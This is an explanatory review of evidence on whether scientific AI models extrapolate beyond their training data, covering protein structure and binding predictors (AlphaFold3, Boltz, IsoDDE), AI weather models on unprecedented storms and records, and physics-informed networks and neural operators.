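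Training on the missing kind of data helps. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulations of moving molecules as well as on solved structures. For single proteins and pairs of proteins, it produced about half of the states that the simulations reached, far more than models without simulation training did. This comparison was with simulations, so it does not show how well the model matches real proteins.

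### More sequences and larger models

Protein language models learn from sequences alone, by predicting missing amino acids much as text models predict words. Researchers use them to judge mutations by comparing the probability of the mutated sequence with that of the original:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence).

With natural logarithms, a score of −2.3 means that the model gives the mutated sequence a tenth of the original's probability. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so an improbable sequence is more likely to be a damaged protein. The ProteinGym benchmark compares such scores with laboratory measurements of many mutants. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutants correctly and about 0 if its ranking is random.

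*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared 14 models trained the same way on successive yearly releases of a sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. The database grew many times over, but across 213 ProteinGym datasets the correlation between the models' predictions and experimental measurements rose and fell from year to year without steady improvement.

That experiment varied the data but not the size of the network. In the *ProtLingo* (2026) comparisons, larger models generally still scored highest, although a more compact design achieved more per parameter. So the 2025 evidence shows that adding sequences of the same kind has stopped helping with mutations, but it does not show whether larger models help.

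The plateau may arise because the models learn something slightly different from what the test measures. A perfect model of natural sequences would give the frequency of each one, which depends on whether the protein works but also on its ancestry and on which organisms researchers have chosen to sequence. Distance from the data is probably not the cause, because most of the mutants differ from a natural protein by only a few amino acids. More relevant inputs can still help. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) describes PoET-2, which takes a protein's relatives and structure as input along with its sequence, and reports the best results so far on difficult mutations.

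### New drug molecules in familiar pockets

AlphaFold3 and similar programs also predict how a protein binds a small molecule, such as a drug. Researchers call this co-folding because the program predicts the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. Drug molecules have no evolutionary relatives to align, so the models must learn binding mainly from solved complexes, which are much scarcer than sequences.

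On PoseBusters, a standard test, AlphaFold3 placed 80.5 percent of molecules within 2 ångströms of their true positions, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87 percent of the complexes in that test closely resemble ones in the training data. They therefore built Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff of September 2021, and sorted them by similarity to the training data.

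The similarity measure multiplies two quantities. One is how well the molecule's shape and chemical features overlap with those of a molecule in a training complex, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other is the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins have in common. For example, an overlap of 60 in a pocket that is 80 percent shared gives a similarity of 48. The final score is the highest similarity to any training complex. A prediction counts as correct if the molecule is within 2 ångströms of its true position and its distances to the protein are accurate.

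For all four models tested, including AlphaFold3, the success rate fell as the complexes became less similar to the training data. The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. A conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit using approximate physics, did about equally well at every level of similarity when given the protein's true shape. The models mostly found the right pocket but failed on new positions of molecules in otherwise familiar pockets.

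A much simpler method than AlphaFold3 finds the closest training complex and lays the new molecule over the old one. On the complexes most similar to the training data, it came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy, at least when judged by the molecule's position alone. This doesn't prove that AlphaFold3 also copies, but it shows that high accuracy on such complexes requires little more than copying.

Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on almost two more years of data, which added more than 25,000 entries. These entries moved many test complexes into the high-similarity groups, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 was not clearly better than its predecessor. The theory of coverage predicts this result. However, the least similar groups contained few complexes, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain.

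Runs N' Poses measures extrapolation more directly than the other tests in this section because it grades cases by their distance from the training data before errors are examined. The result still depends on how similarity is measured. Most of the successes at low similarity involve molecules, such as relatives of amino acids, that appear in the archive in many different pockets, so the training data covered these cases better than their similarity scores suggest.

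### Binding sites that no longer fit

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered binding sites so that the molecule should no longer fit. Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, then ran the altered protein through four co-folding models. They also used physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the site.

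| Change to the 11 amino acids | ATP bound in simulations | Predictions of the co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in its usual place |
| All replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in nearly the same place |
| All replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky | 0% | ATP still in or near the site |
| Each replaced by a very different amino acid | 0% | ATP still in the site |

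The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulations show that ATP would often stay in the site. The last two rows are much stronger evidence. Phenylalanine fills the site, and some predictions placed atoms on top of one another.

The models behaved similarly on a MEK1 complex that, unlike CDK2 with ATP, was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran them through AlphaFold3. After each kind of change, more than half of the molecules that AlphaFold3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position.

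They suggest that the alignment is partly responsible. A search for relatives of the altered protein returns much the same sequences as before, so most of the model's input does not change. The model then gives the altered protein the answer for its nearest familiar case, much as a video generator sped up slow balls to match its training examples. The test is an unusual kind of extrapolation because it combines a familiar protein with a pocket that evolution would not have produced. Drug researchers rarely need predictions for such proteins, but they do need predictions that change when a small chemical modification moves a molecule to a new position.

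The models did respond to some changes in the molecule itself. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one by one to glucose, which weakens its binding to the protein. In simulations, the sugar stayed bound 81 percent of the time with one added group and 6 percent with two. Chai-1 moved it out of the binding site too early, after the first group, while AlphaFold3 moved it out gradually. Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site after all the additions.

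### Confidence scores and useful predictions

Co-folding models attach a confidence score to each prediction, so users can recognize an unreliable prediction if its score is low. Škrinjar and colleagues tested these scores on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so guessing would be correct half the time. Boltz-1's scores classified 70 to 90 percent of the predictions correctly, while the other three models' scores stayed below 75 percent. The scores worked about as well for unfamiliar complexes as for familiar ones. But the best cutoff ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, so users can't apply the same cutoff to every model.

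AlphaFold3's confidence scores were less helpful for the altered binding sites. Among complexes with scores above 80 out of 100, it left 42 to 52 percent of the molecules in their original positions, compared with 78 percent when the sites were intact. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes judging accuracy by whether 25 predictions for the same complex agree. However, a model that has memorised a position could give the same wrong answer 25 times, so agreement may be a poor guide in these cases.

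These models are better suited to placing new molecules in a well-known protein, which drug researchers often need to do. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested them on newly solved complexes of Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put the molecule in the right part of the site in 92 to 94 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for a docking program. They also accurately placed molecules unlike those in the training data. Because the protein was familiar, the test measures extrapolation to new molecules but not to new pockets.

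Predictions can also be useful without being exact. The published version, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, cites searches for new drug candidates in which AlphaFold2's predicted structures led to about as many good molecules as experimental structures. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, reports that its models designed new proteins that bind their targets in laboratory tests. Like the catheter designed with neural operators, such a protein can be new while the forces that hold it to its target are well covered by the training data.

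### The hardest complexes in 2026

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced that its IsoDDE system had more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives the success rates. Jang, Kim and Ahn later tested four other models on low-similarity complexes in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026).

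| Model | Isomorphic's test | Jang, Kim and Ahn's test |
|---|---|---|
| IsoDDE | 50% | not tested |
| AlphaFold3 | 23.3% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | not tested | 27.8% |
| Protenix | not tested | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | not tested | 15.6% |

Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, has only 76 complexes in the hardest group, so a success rate near 25 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Most of the differences among the four models in the last column could therefore be chance, but IsoDDE's lead is too large for that. Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of all four models. This raised ESMFold2's success rate only to 28.9 percent, the same as AlphaFold3's, although the same method brought much larger gains on antibodies. The four models may share the same gaps because they learned from largely the same public structures.

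IsoDDE's result may be a real advance in extrapolation, but outsiders can't tell how Isomorphic achieved it, and the company has no plans to publish its method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who was especially impressed by the predictions for unfamiliar molecules, says that the company "must’ve done something pretty novel". Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that Isomorphic had tried to obtain drug companies' private structures, whose effect on the result is unknown. If the training data included private complexes like those in the test, the hardest group would be more familiar to IsoDDE than to AlphaFold3, and part of the gain would be interpolation. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team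 is still finding large improvements with public data.

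## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond the historical record?

Most AI weather models learn from the same public dataset, so outsiders can check whether a test case resembles the training data. They cannot do this for IsoDDE. Each day's weather also provides new test cases.

The dataset, ERA5, is a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make a reanalysis, a physics model forecasts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, a program adjusts that forecast to fit the observations from that time, and the adjusted state becomes the start of the next forecast. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at about a million points around the globe, roughly 28 kilometres apart, including places where nobody took a measurement.

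FourCastNet, Anandkumar's weather model, learned from snapshots of the atmosphere taken every six hours from 1979 to 2015. Each snapshot has 20 variables at every grid point, or about 20 million numbers. The network learned to predict each snapshot from the one before. To forecast five days ahead, it makes 20 six-hour predictions, using each as the input for the next.

The training data come partly from a physics model, which fills the gaps between observations, so the winds and pressures in the ERA5 reanalysis fit together much as the equations of motion require. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI models usually also get their starting state from a physics model, and conclude that AI shifts the need for physics models without removing it. But a reanalysis covers only weather that happened. It contains examples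 of moderate hurricanes for a network to learn from, and no example of a hurricane stronger than all those on record.

### Training without the strongest storms

Meteorologists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but missing from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the model FourCastNet on gray swans by removing the strongest tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) from its training data.

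They judged a storm's strength by the pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). They removed every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which cut a quarter of the data and nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three classes. For comparison, they made four other training sets, and they trained five networks on each of the five sets, for a total of 25. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

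| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All snapshots | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of the snapshots missing at random, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| No strong storms anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in one ocean basin (western Pacific or North Atlantic) | In that basin, storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

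Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour within 24 hours in 2023. The networks trained on strong storms predicted this about a day late. The networks trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken, and then kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days of the forecast. Across the 20 storms, when a forecast started after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, these networks also predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths they had trained on.

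The usual accuracy scores did not reveal this failure. The networks trained without strong storms forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others.

The training data for these networks included pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms outside the tropics often go that low. These examples did not help, because tropical cyclones work differently. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds blow near the centre. A winter storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its low pressure often comes with light winds. As with the cows on the beach, the training data included the low pressures but not in combination with the other features of a tropical cyclone.

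Training on strong storms from another ocean helped, even though the inputs contain enough information about location for a network to treat each basin separately. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms from that basin matched those trained on everything. Their weaker results on the other 10 may be due to having fewer strong storms to learn from, since the western Pacific accounts for about half of all the strong storms.

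Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical rule. Away from the ground, the pressure force pulling air into a cyclone roughly balances the effects of its rotation and of the Earth's spin:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed at distance r from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f measures the Earth's spin at that latitude. The storms in ERA5 follow this rule. The forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. Breaking the rule therefore can't explain why only one group of networks failed.

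The test is harsher than real forecasting, since a model that has trained on Category 5 storms will probably never meet one three categories stronger. But the networks' forecasts went only about 8 hPa beyond the limit of their training data, so even a storm modestly outside that range could be forecast poorly. The experiment covers one fairly old model, chosen because training it took little compute. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limit because they learn in the same way.

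Simulated storms might supply the extreme examples that the historical record lacks. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it into a storm like Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They did the same with four other Atlantic hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data.

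### Dubai's rainfall and translocation

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to the ERA5 reanalysis, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the highest total for that area in their training data was 33. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast more than 40. Both models therefore forecast rainfall far above the local record they were trained on, but the case doesn't show an advantage for AI, because ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm well.

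They could have done so in two ways. A model can learn from weaker storms in the same place, which Sun and colleagues call extrapolation, or from similar storms elsewhere that were at least as strong, which they call translocation. The Dubai storm was an ordinary type of mid-latitude storm that drew unusually moist air northwards. The training data contain many such storms with as much rain, the wettest of which produced 126 millimetres in 12 hours.

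Training on the whole globe makes up for a short record. By one estimate, Dubai gets a day this wet about once in 150 years, so a 40-year record from Dubai alone has only a 23 percent chance of including one. But if 100 regions had similar storms at the same rate, the record would cover 4,000 region-years and include about 27 such days.

To test for translocation, Sun and colleagues continued training GraphCast on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, though it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed. So GraphCast clearly uses distant storms. But the altered data falsely paired even the strongest storms with modest rain, so the test doesn't show what the model would have done with no information about strong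 storms. The cyclone experiment is better evidence against extrapolation because it removed the storms instead of altering them.

An event like Dubai's is therefore unprecedented in the training data for its region but has precedents elsewhere in the data. Sun and colleagues speculate that GraphCast's internal representation may place similar storms from distant regions close together, which would make the forecast an interpolation. They distinguish such a regional gray swan from a global one, which is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

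GraphCast also underestimated some events well inside its training range. The five wettest storms of this type in its test years brought 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, but five days ahead it forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres. A third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead. Rarity cannot explain that difference, because the storm was equally rare in both forecasts. Sun and colleagues attribute much of it to smoothing, which blurs small, intense features more in longer-range forecasts.

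### Broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at every land point outside Antarctica. They then looked for later values that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can account for thousands of these because it covers many points.

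Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single physics forecast. Over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors, but for record-breaking events HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and they underestimated events more, almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if they had a soft cap near the local record, whereas the equations of a physics model have no such cap.

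Each of these AI models gives a single forecast, and developers usually train such models to minimise squared error. If an outcome y has an average of μ, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + (μ − f)².

The forecast does not affect the first term, so the best choice is f = μ. Suppose that, given today's conditions, the possible temperatures in three days' time follow a bell curve around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The record has a 16 percent chance of being broken, but the best forecast by squared error is still 38 °C, so a perfectly trained model will never predict a record in these conditions.

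The shortfall also grows with the margin, as the same example shows:

| Days warmer than | Share of all such days | Average temperature on those days | Shortfall of the 38 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

This pattern appears because the table selects days by how hot they turned out to be, not because of a cap. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that a growing shortfall is not evidence of a limit on extrapolation.

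Averaging doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. If HRES were just a random draw from the same bell curve, its typical error on the record days would be 3.8 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the constant forecast of 38 °C. HRES may have had better information about those days, but the errors also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current atmosphere from which HRES starts. This is standard practice, since it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis, and HRES still did better.

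Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, measuring every model against the same reference dataset each time. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was the operational analysis. HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on wind records against both datasets, so that part of the original finding is better supported.

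ERA5 and the operational analysis often disagree about whether a heat record was broken. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 in both.

### Scoring the days when nothing happened

Checking only the records that occurred creates another problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicts a record every day will do very well on the days when one falls, and the false alarms on other days won't count. A fair score has to cover every day and reward honest probabilities. The Brier score does this by averaging (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In the example above, an honest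 forecast of 16 percent averages 0.13, while always forecasting 0 percent averages 0.16 and always forecasting 100 percent averages 0.84.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still did better, but this comparison again used single forecasts, which don't include probabilities.

Forecast centres get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts called members. If 8 of 50 members break a record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 16 percent. ECMWF's physics ensemble starts its members from slightly different states. Newer AI models produce ensembles by adding randomness inside the network. They are trained to get the whole spread of outcomes right, so their members are not averages of the possible outcomes.

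Wessel and colleagues compared such ensembles' forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They included a version of the physics ensemble with a statistical correction learned from its errors in 2018 and 2019. The Brier scores and the last column are for forecasts three days ahead, and the ideal value in the last column is 1.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
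|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (ECMWF) | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics with correction | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind) | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 (Google DeepMind) | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the physics ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. But the first column of figures counts only records that were broken, so it has the same flaw as the earlier tests. The corrected physics ensemble does as well as WeatherNext 2 on that measure, partly because it forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. The Brier scores are better evidence for the AI ensembles because they include every day. The correction's success also shows that much of the physics ensemble's error was systematic bias.

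When checked against 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's forecasts had an advantage on the Brier score of 10 percent at three days and 19 percent at three and a half. Against ERA5 data, the ranking depended on the measure and the time of day. Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a model trained on data through 2021. Some of these records may therefore not have exceeded the extremes in its training data.

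Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by defining records up to 2021. They tested four AI ensembles on 2022 with a score that covers every day and combines the chance of a record with its size. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles' two-day forecasts scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics ensemble's on heat and 34 to 41 percent better on cold. For wind, three were 16 to 19 percent better and the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29 percent worse. The gains shrank in longer forecasts. At ten days, two of the three that had beaten the physics ensemble on wind fell slightly behind it for winds far beyond the record.

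The advantage on heat grew to between 55 and 62 percent for temperatures far beyond the record. This is weak evidence against a cap, because only 28 cases were that extreme and most or all of the gain came from days without such heat. The physics ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, perhaps partly because its climate differs from that of ERA5, which was used to define the records.

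The evidence for extreme cold is more convincing because it comes from 203 cases that actually happened. WeatherNext 2's score on them averaged 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics ensemble (lower is better). AI ensembles can therefore make good forecasts beyond a local record, at least for temperature. However, the result may again be translocation, since 40 °C was extraordinary for London and not for southern Spain. Wessel and colleagues state that their findings do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

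The peer-reviewed literature is still more favourable to physics models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 73 papers and found good agreement that AI models are mostly better at forecasting temperature extremes within the historical range, cyclone paths and the position of large weather systems. Physics models tend to be better at forecasting the intensity of events, and the evidence on extreme rain is mixed. The review also favours physics models for record-breaking events, but only a handful of the papers address them, and the search excluded preprints such as the two October studies.

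A model can be right about an event's timing and wrong about its strength, as one case in the review shows. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted when and where the front would arrive better than physics models did, but they missed how sharp it was. The researchers who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned from their training data how fast fronts typically move. That would explain the good timing, but it would not have helped the models predict the front's unusual sharpness.

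### Cyclone intensity

AI forecasts have persistently underestimated the strength of storms, partly because of their training data, ERA5. Its grid points are 28 kilometres apart, too far to capture the narrow ring of strongest wind around a cyclone's centre, so it underestimates peak winds even in the storms it contains.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast the positions of about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics ensemble did. The peak winds it forecast were still too weak, even though its developers had continued its training on ECMWF's more detailed analysis. Stronger winds came with lower pressure almost as consistently in its forecasts as in the operational analysis, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.88 respectively.

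Google DeepMind then trained a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, directly on observed storms. It learned from about 20 terabytes of global weather data and about 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 cyclones, including their measured winds (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). For storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day wind forecasts were 3.75 knots (about 7 kilometres per hour) more accurate than those of the specialised high-resolution physics model that the US weather agency uses. Its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble.

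It also did better on rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Forecasters score this by dividing the correct predictions by the sum of correct predictions, false alarms and missed events. The model scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading physics models. A tiny dataset of the right kind fixed much of a problem that decades of coarse weather data had not. Because the cyclone records cover strong storms well, this result shows the benefit of better coverage and doesn't test extrapolation.

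Physics models are still useful. The US National Hurricane Center averages several models to forecast intensity, and this average beat WeatherNext Cyclones on forecasts further ahead. Combining the two reduced the average's error by 5 to 14 percent. Unusual paths may also remain difficult. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, a 2025 study of Pangu-Weather, found that the model predicted cyclone paths better than physics models overall but did worse on storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Pangu-Weather gives only one forecast, so newer ensembles may do better on such turns.

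### Climates nobody has observed

A weather forecast starts from the observed atmosphere and runs for days, so its starting state already includes much of the effect of a warmer climate. Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues in which AI models kept fairly good short-range skill in a changed climate. A climate projection for 2080, by contrast, has to estimate how weather statistics respond to levels of greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use that have no precedent in the record. Beucler and colleagues think that learning this response from observations alone appears infeasible.

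Translocation, or learning from similar events in other regions, could fill only part of the gap in the historical record. Future summers in Paris may resemble those of a hotter city today, but no place on Earth now has the climate that hotter tropics would have.

Beucler and colleagues set two minimum requirements for AI models of the climate. First, the model must receive the drivers of change as explicit inputs that researchers can vary independently. A network that never receives the carbon dioxide level cannot respond to a change in it. Even a network that does receive it could confuse its effects with those of other changes, because carbon dioxide has risen alongside them throughout the record. Second, researchers must test the model on conditions outside its training data, including extremes and climates that never occurred.

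Developers can meet the first requirement by training on physics-based climate simulations in which researchers change one driver at a time, or by combining a physics model with learned parts. In both cases, the extrapolation comes from the physics. The main attraction of AI models is their speed. They run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics models, so they could simulate thousands of years of weather to estimate how often the rarest storms occur.

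Sun and colleagues doubt that such long simulations would help with the rarest storms if the network was trained on a short record. A network that cannot go beyond the cyclones in 40 years of data will not produce stronger ones in 4,000 simulated years, so it would underestimate the strength of a once-in-500-years storm. They suggest checking a long AI simulation against a dataset that covers at least several hundred years. Only physics-based climate models can produce such a dataset, so an AI model could match it and still have the same errors as those models.

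## Does building physics into a model let it extrapolate?

In climate projection, the extrapolation comes from physics-based simulations. Anandkumar and others want to build some of that physics into the learned model. A developer can penalise a network for breaking a known equation, design it to respect a symmetry, or combine it with a conventional simulation. A developer can also replace the network with a search for an explicit formula. Each method rules out some of the functions that fit the data. This helps with extrapolation if the remaining functions include the true one and differ little from one another outside the data.

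### Penalties for breaking an equation

Many physical laws are partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which a quantity changes in space and in time. In the diffusion equation, for example, the temperature at a point changes at a rate proportional to the curvature of the temperature profile there. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there.

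1. The program measures the network's error on the known starting state and at the edges of the region.
2. It picks other positions and times, and calculates how fast the network's output changes there.
3. It puts those rates into the equation and measures how far the two sides are from balancing. This gap is the residual.
4. It adjusts the parameters to reduce a weighted sum of the two:

loss = α × (squared error at the start and edges) + β × (squared residual).

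The method needs no solved examples, but it assumes that the equation is known and correct.

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained PINNs on four equations for times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen, the error was 0.003 inside the training period and 0.53 after it. The average residual rose from 0.008 to 1.2, so the network's output no longer satisfied the equation. Training penalizes the residual only at the sampled points, so beyond them the equation affects the output only through the parameters learned in training.

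If the equation is known, a developer can sample points up to time 1 and avoid extrapolating. The PINN is then a way of solving the equation. Anandkumar notes that PINNs are often very hard to train on problems that change over time and, even when training succeeds, are typically no faster than conventional solvers.

On the diffusion equation, the PINN extrapolated almost perfectly. Fesser and colleagues explain the difference by treating each solution as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In their diffusion test, the solution is a single wave that keeps its shape and shrinks. In Burgers' equation, the mixture of frequencies shifts as the wave steepens, and the network's predictions did not capture the shift. PINNs also extrapolated well on solutions that combined many frequencies in fixed proportions, so high frequencies alone were not the problem.

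On all four equations, the error grew exponentially with time after the training period. Once a network fitted the training period, more layers, more sample points and longer training made no difference. *An extrapolation-driven network architecture for physics-informed deep learning* (2024) also reports that network size and the number of points hardly matter, and that the equation itself matters most.

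Changes to the training method can improve extrapolation. *DPM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reduced errors beyond the training period by up to 72 percent. Fesser and colleagues trained a network on Burgers' equation at three viscosities (viscosity is a fluid's resistance to flow), then retrained only its last layer for a fourth. This cut the error beyond the training period by 82 percent if the first stage covered times up to 1, and by 51 percent if it stopped at 0.5. The larger gain is mostly interpolation, because the fourth viscosity lay between two of the others and the first stage had already covered the later times. Both versions did worse than an ordinary PINN inside the training period.

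### Neural operators

A PINN solves one problem, so it must be retrained for each new starting state. A neural operator learns from many solved examples to turn a starting state into its solution. It doesn't need to be given the equation, because the examples come from simulations that already solve it. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most widely used design, which works in six steps.

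1. A small network turns the values at each grid point into a longer list of numbers.
2. A Fourier transform rewrites these numbers as a sum of waves, from broad swells to fine ripples.
3. The layer keeps only the broadest waves, typically 12 in each direction, and multiplies them by learned parameters.
4. An inverse transform turns the waves back into values on the grid.
5. The layer adds a learned multiple of each point's own values and applies a nonlinear function.
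6. After four such layers, another small network turns the result into the output.

Steps 2 to 5 make up one layer, which in symbols is

v_new(x) = σ( W v(x) + F⁻¹(R · F v)(x) ),

where F is the Fourier transform, R and W are learned parameters and σ is the nonlinear function. The design assumes that one point influences another in the same way wherever the pair lies, and that broad waves carry most of the information.

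The parameters in R apply to waves rather than grid points, so the same network can run on any evenly spaced grid. Li and colleagues trained one on turbulent flow on a 64 × 64 grid and ran it on a 256 × 256 grid. On the finer grid, the network took 0.005 seconds and a conventional solver took 2.2 seconds.

### Why a finer grid is not a new regime

A network run on a finer grid is usually describing the same kind of flow at more points, rather than extrapolating to a new physical regime, such as a flow with a viscosity outside the training range. Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* reports that neural operators trained on 128 × 128 grids stayed accurate on 64 × 64 and 256 × 256 grids, while conventional networks generally got worse. In a test on flow through a porous material in *SirenFNO* (2026), a Fourier operator trained on a 32 × 32 grid had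 an error of 0.073 on that grid and 0.080 on a 64 × 64 grid.

A finer grid can also reveal ripples that the coarse one could not show. A grid with 16 points along each side can represent waves of up to 8 cycles. On that grid, a wave with 10 cycles can look identical to one with 6 because the two have the same height at every grid point, an effect called aliasing.

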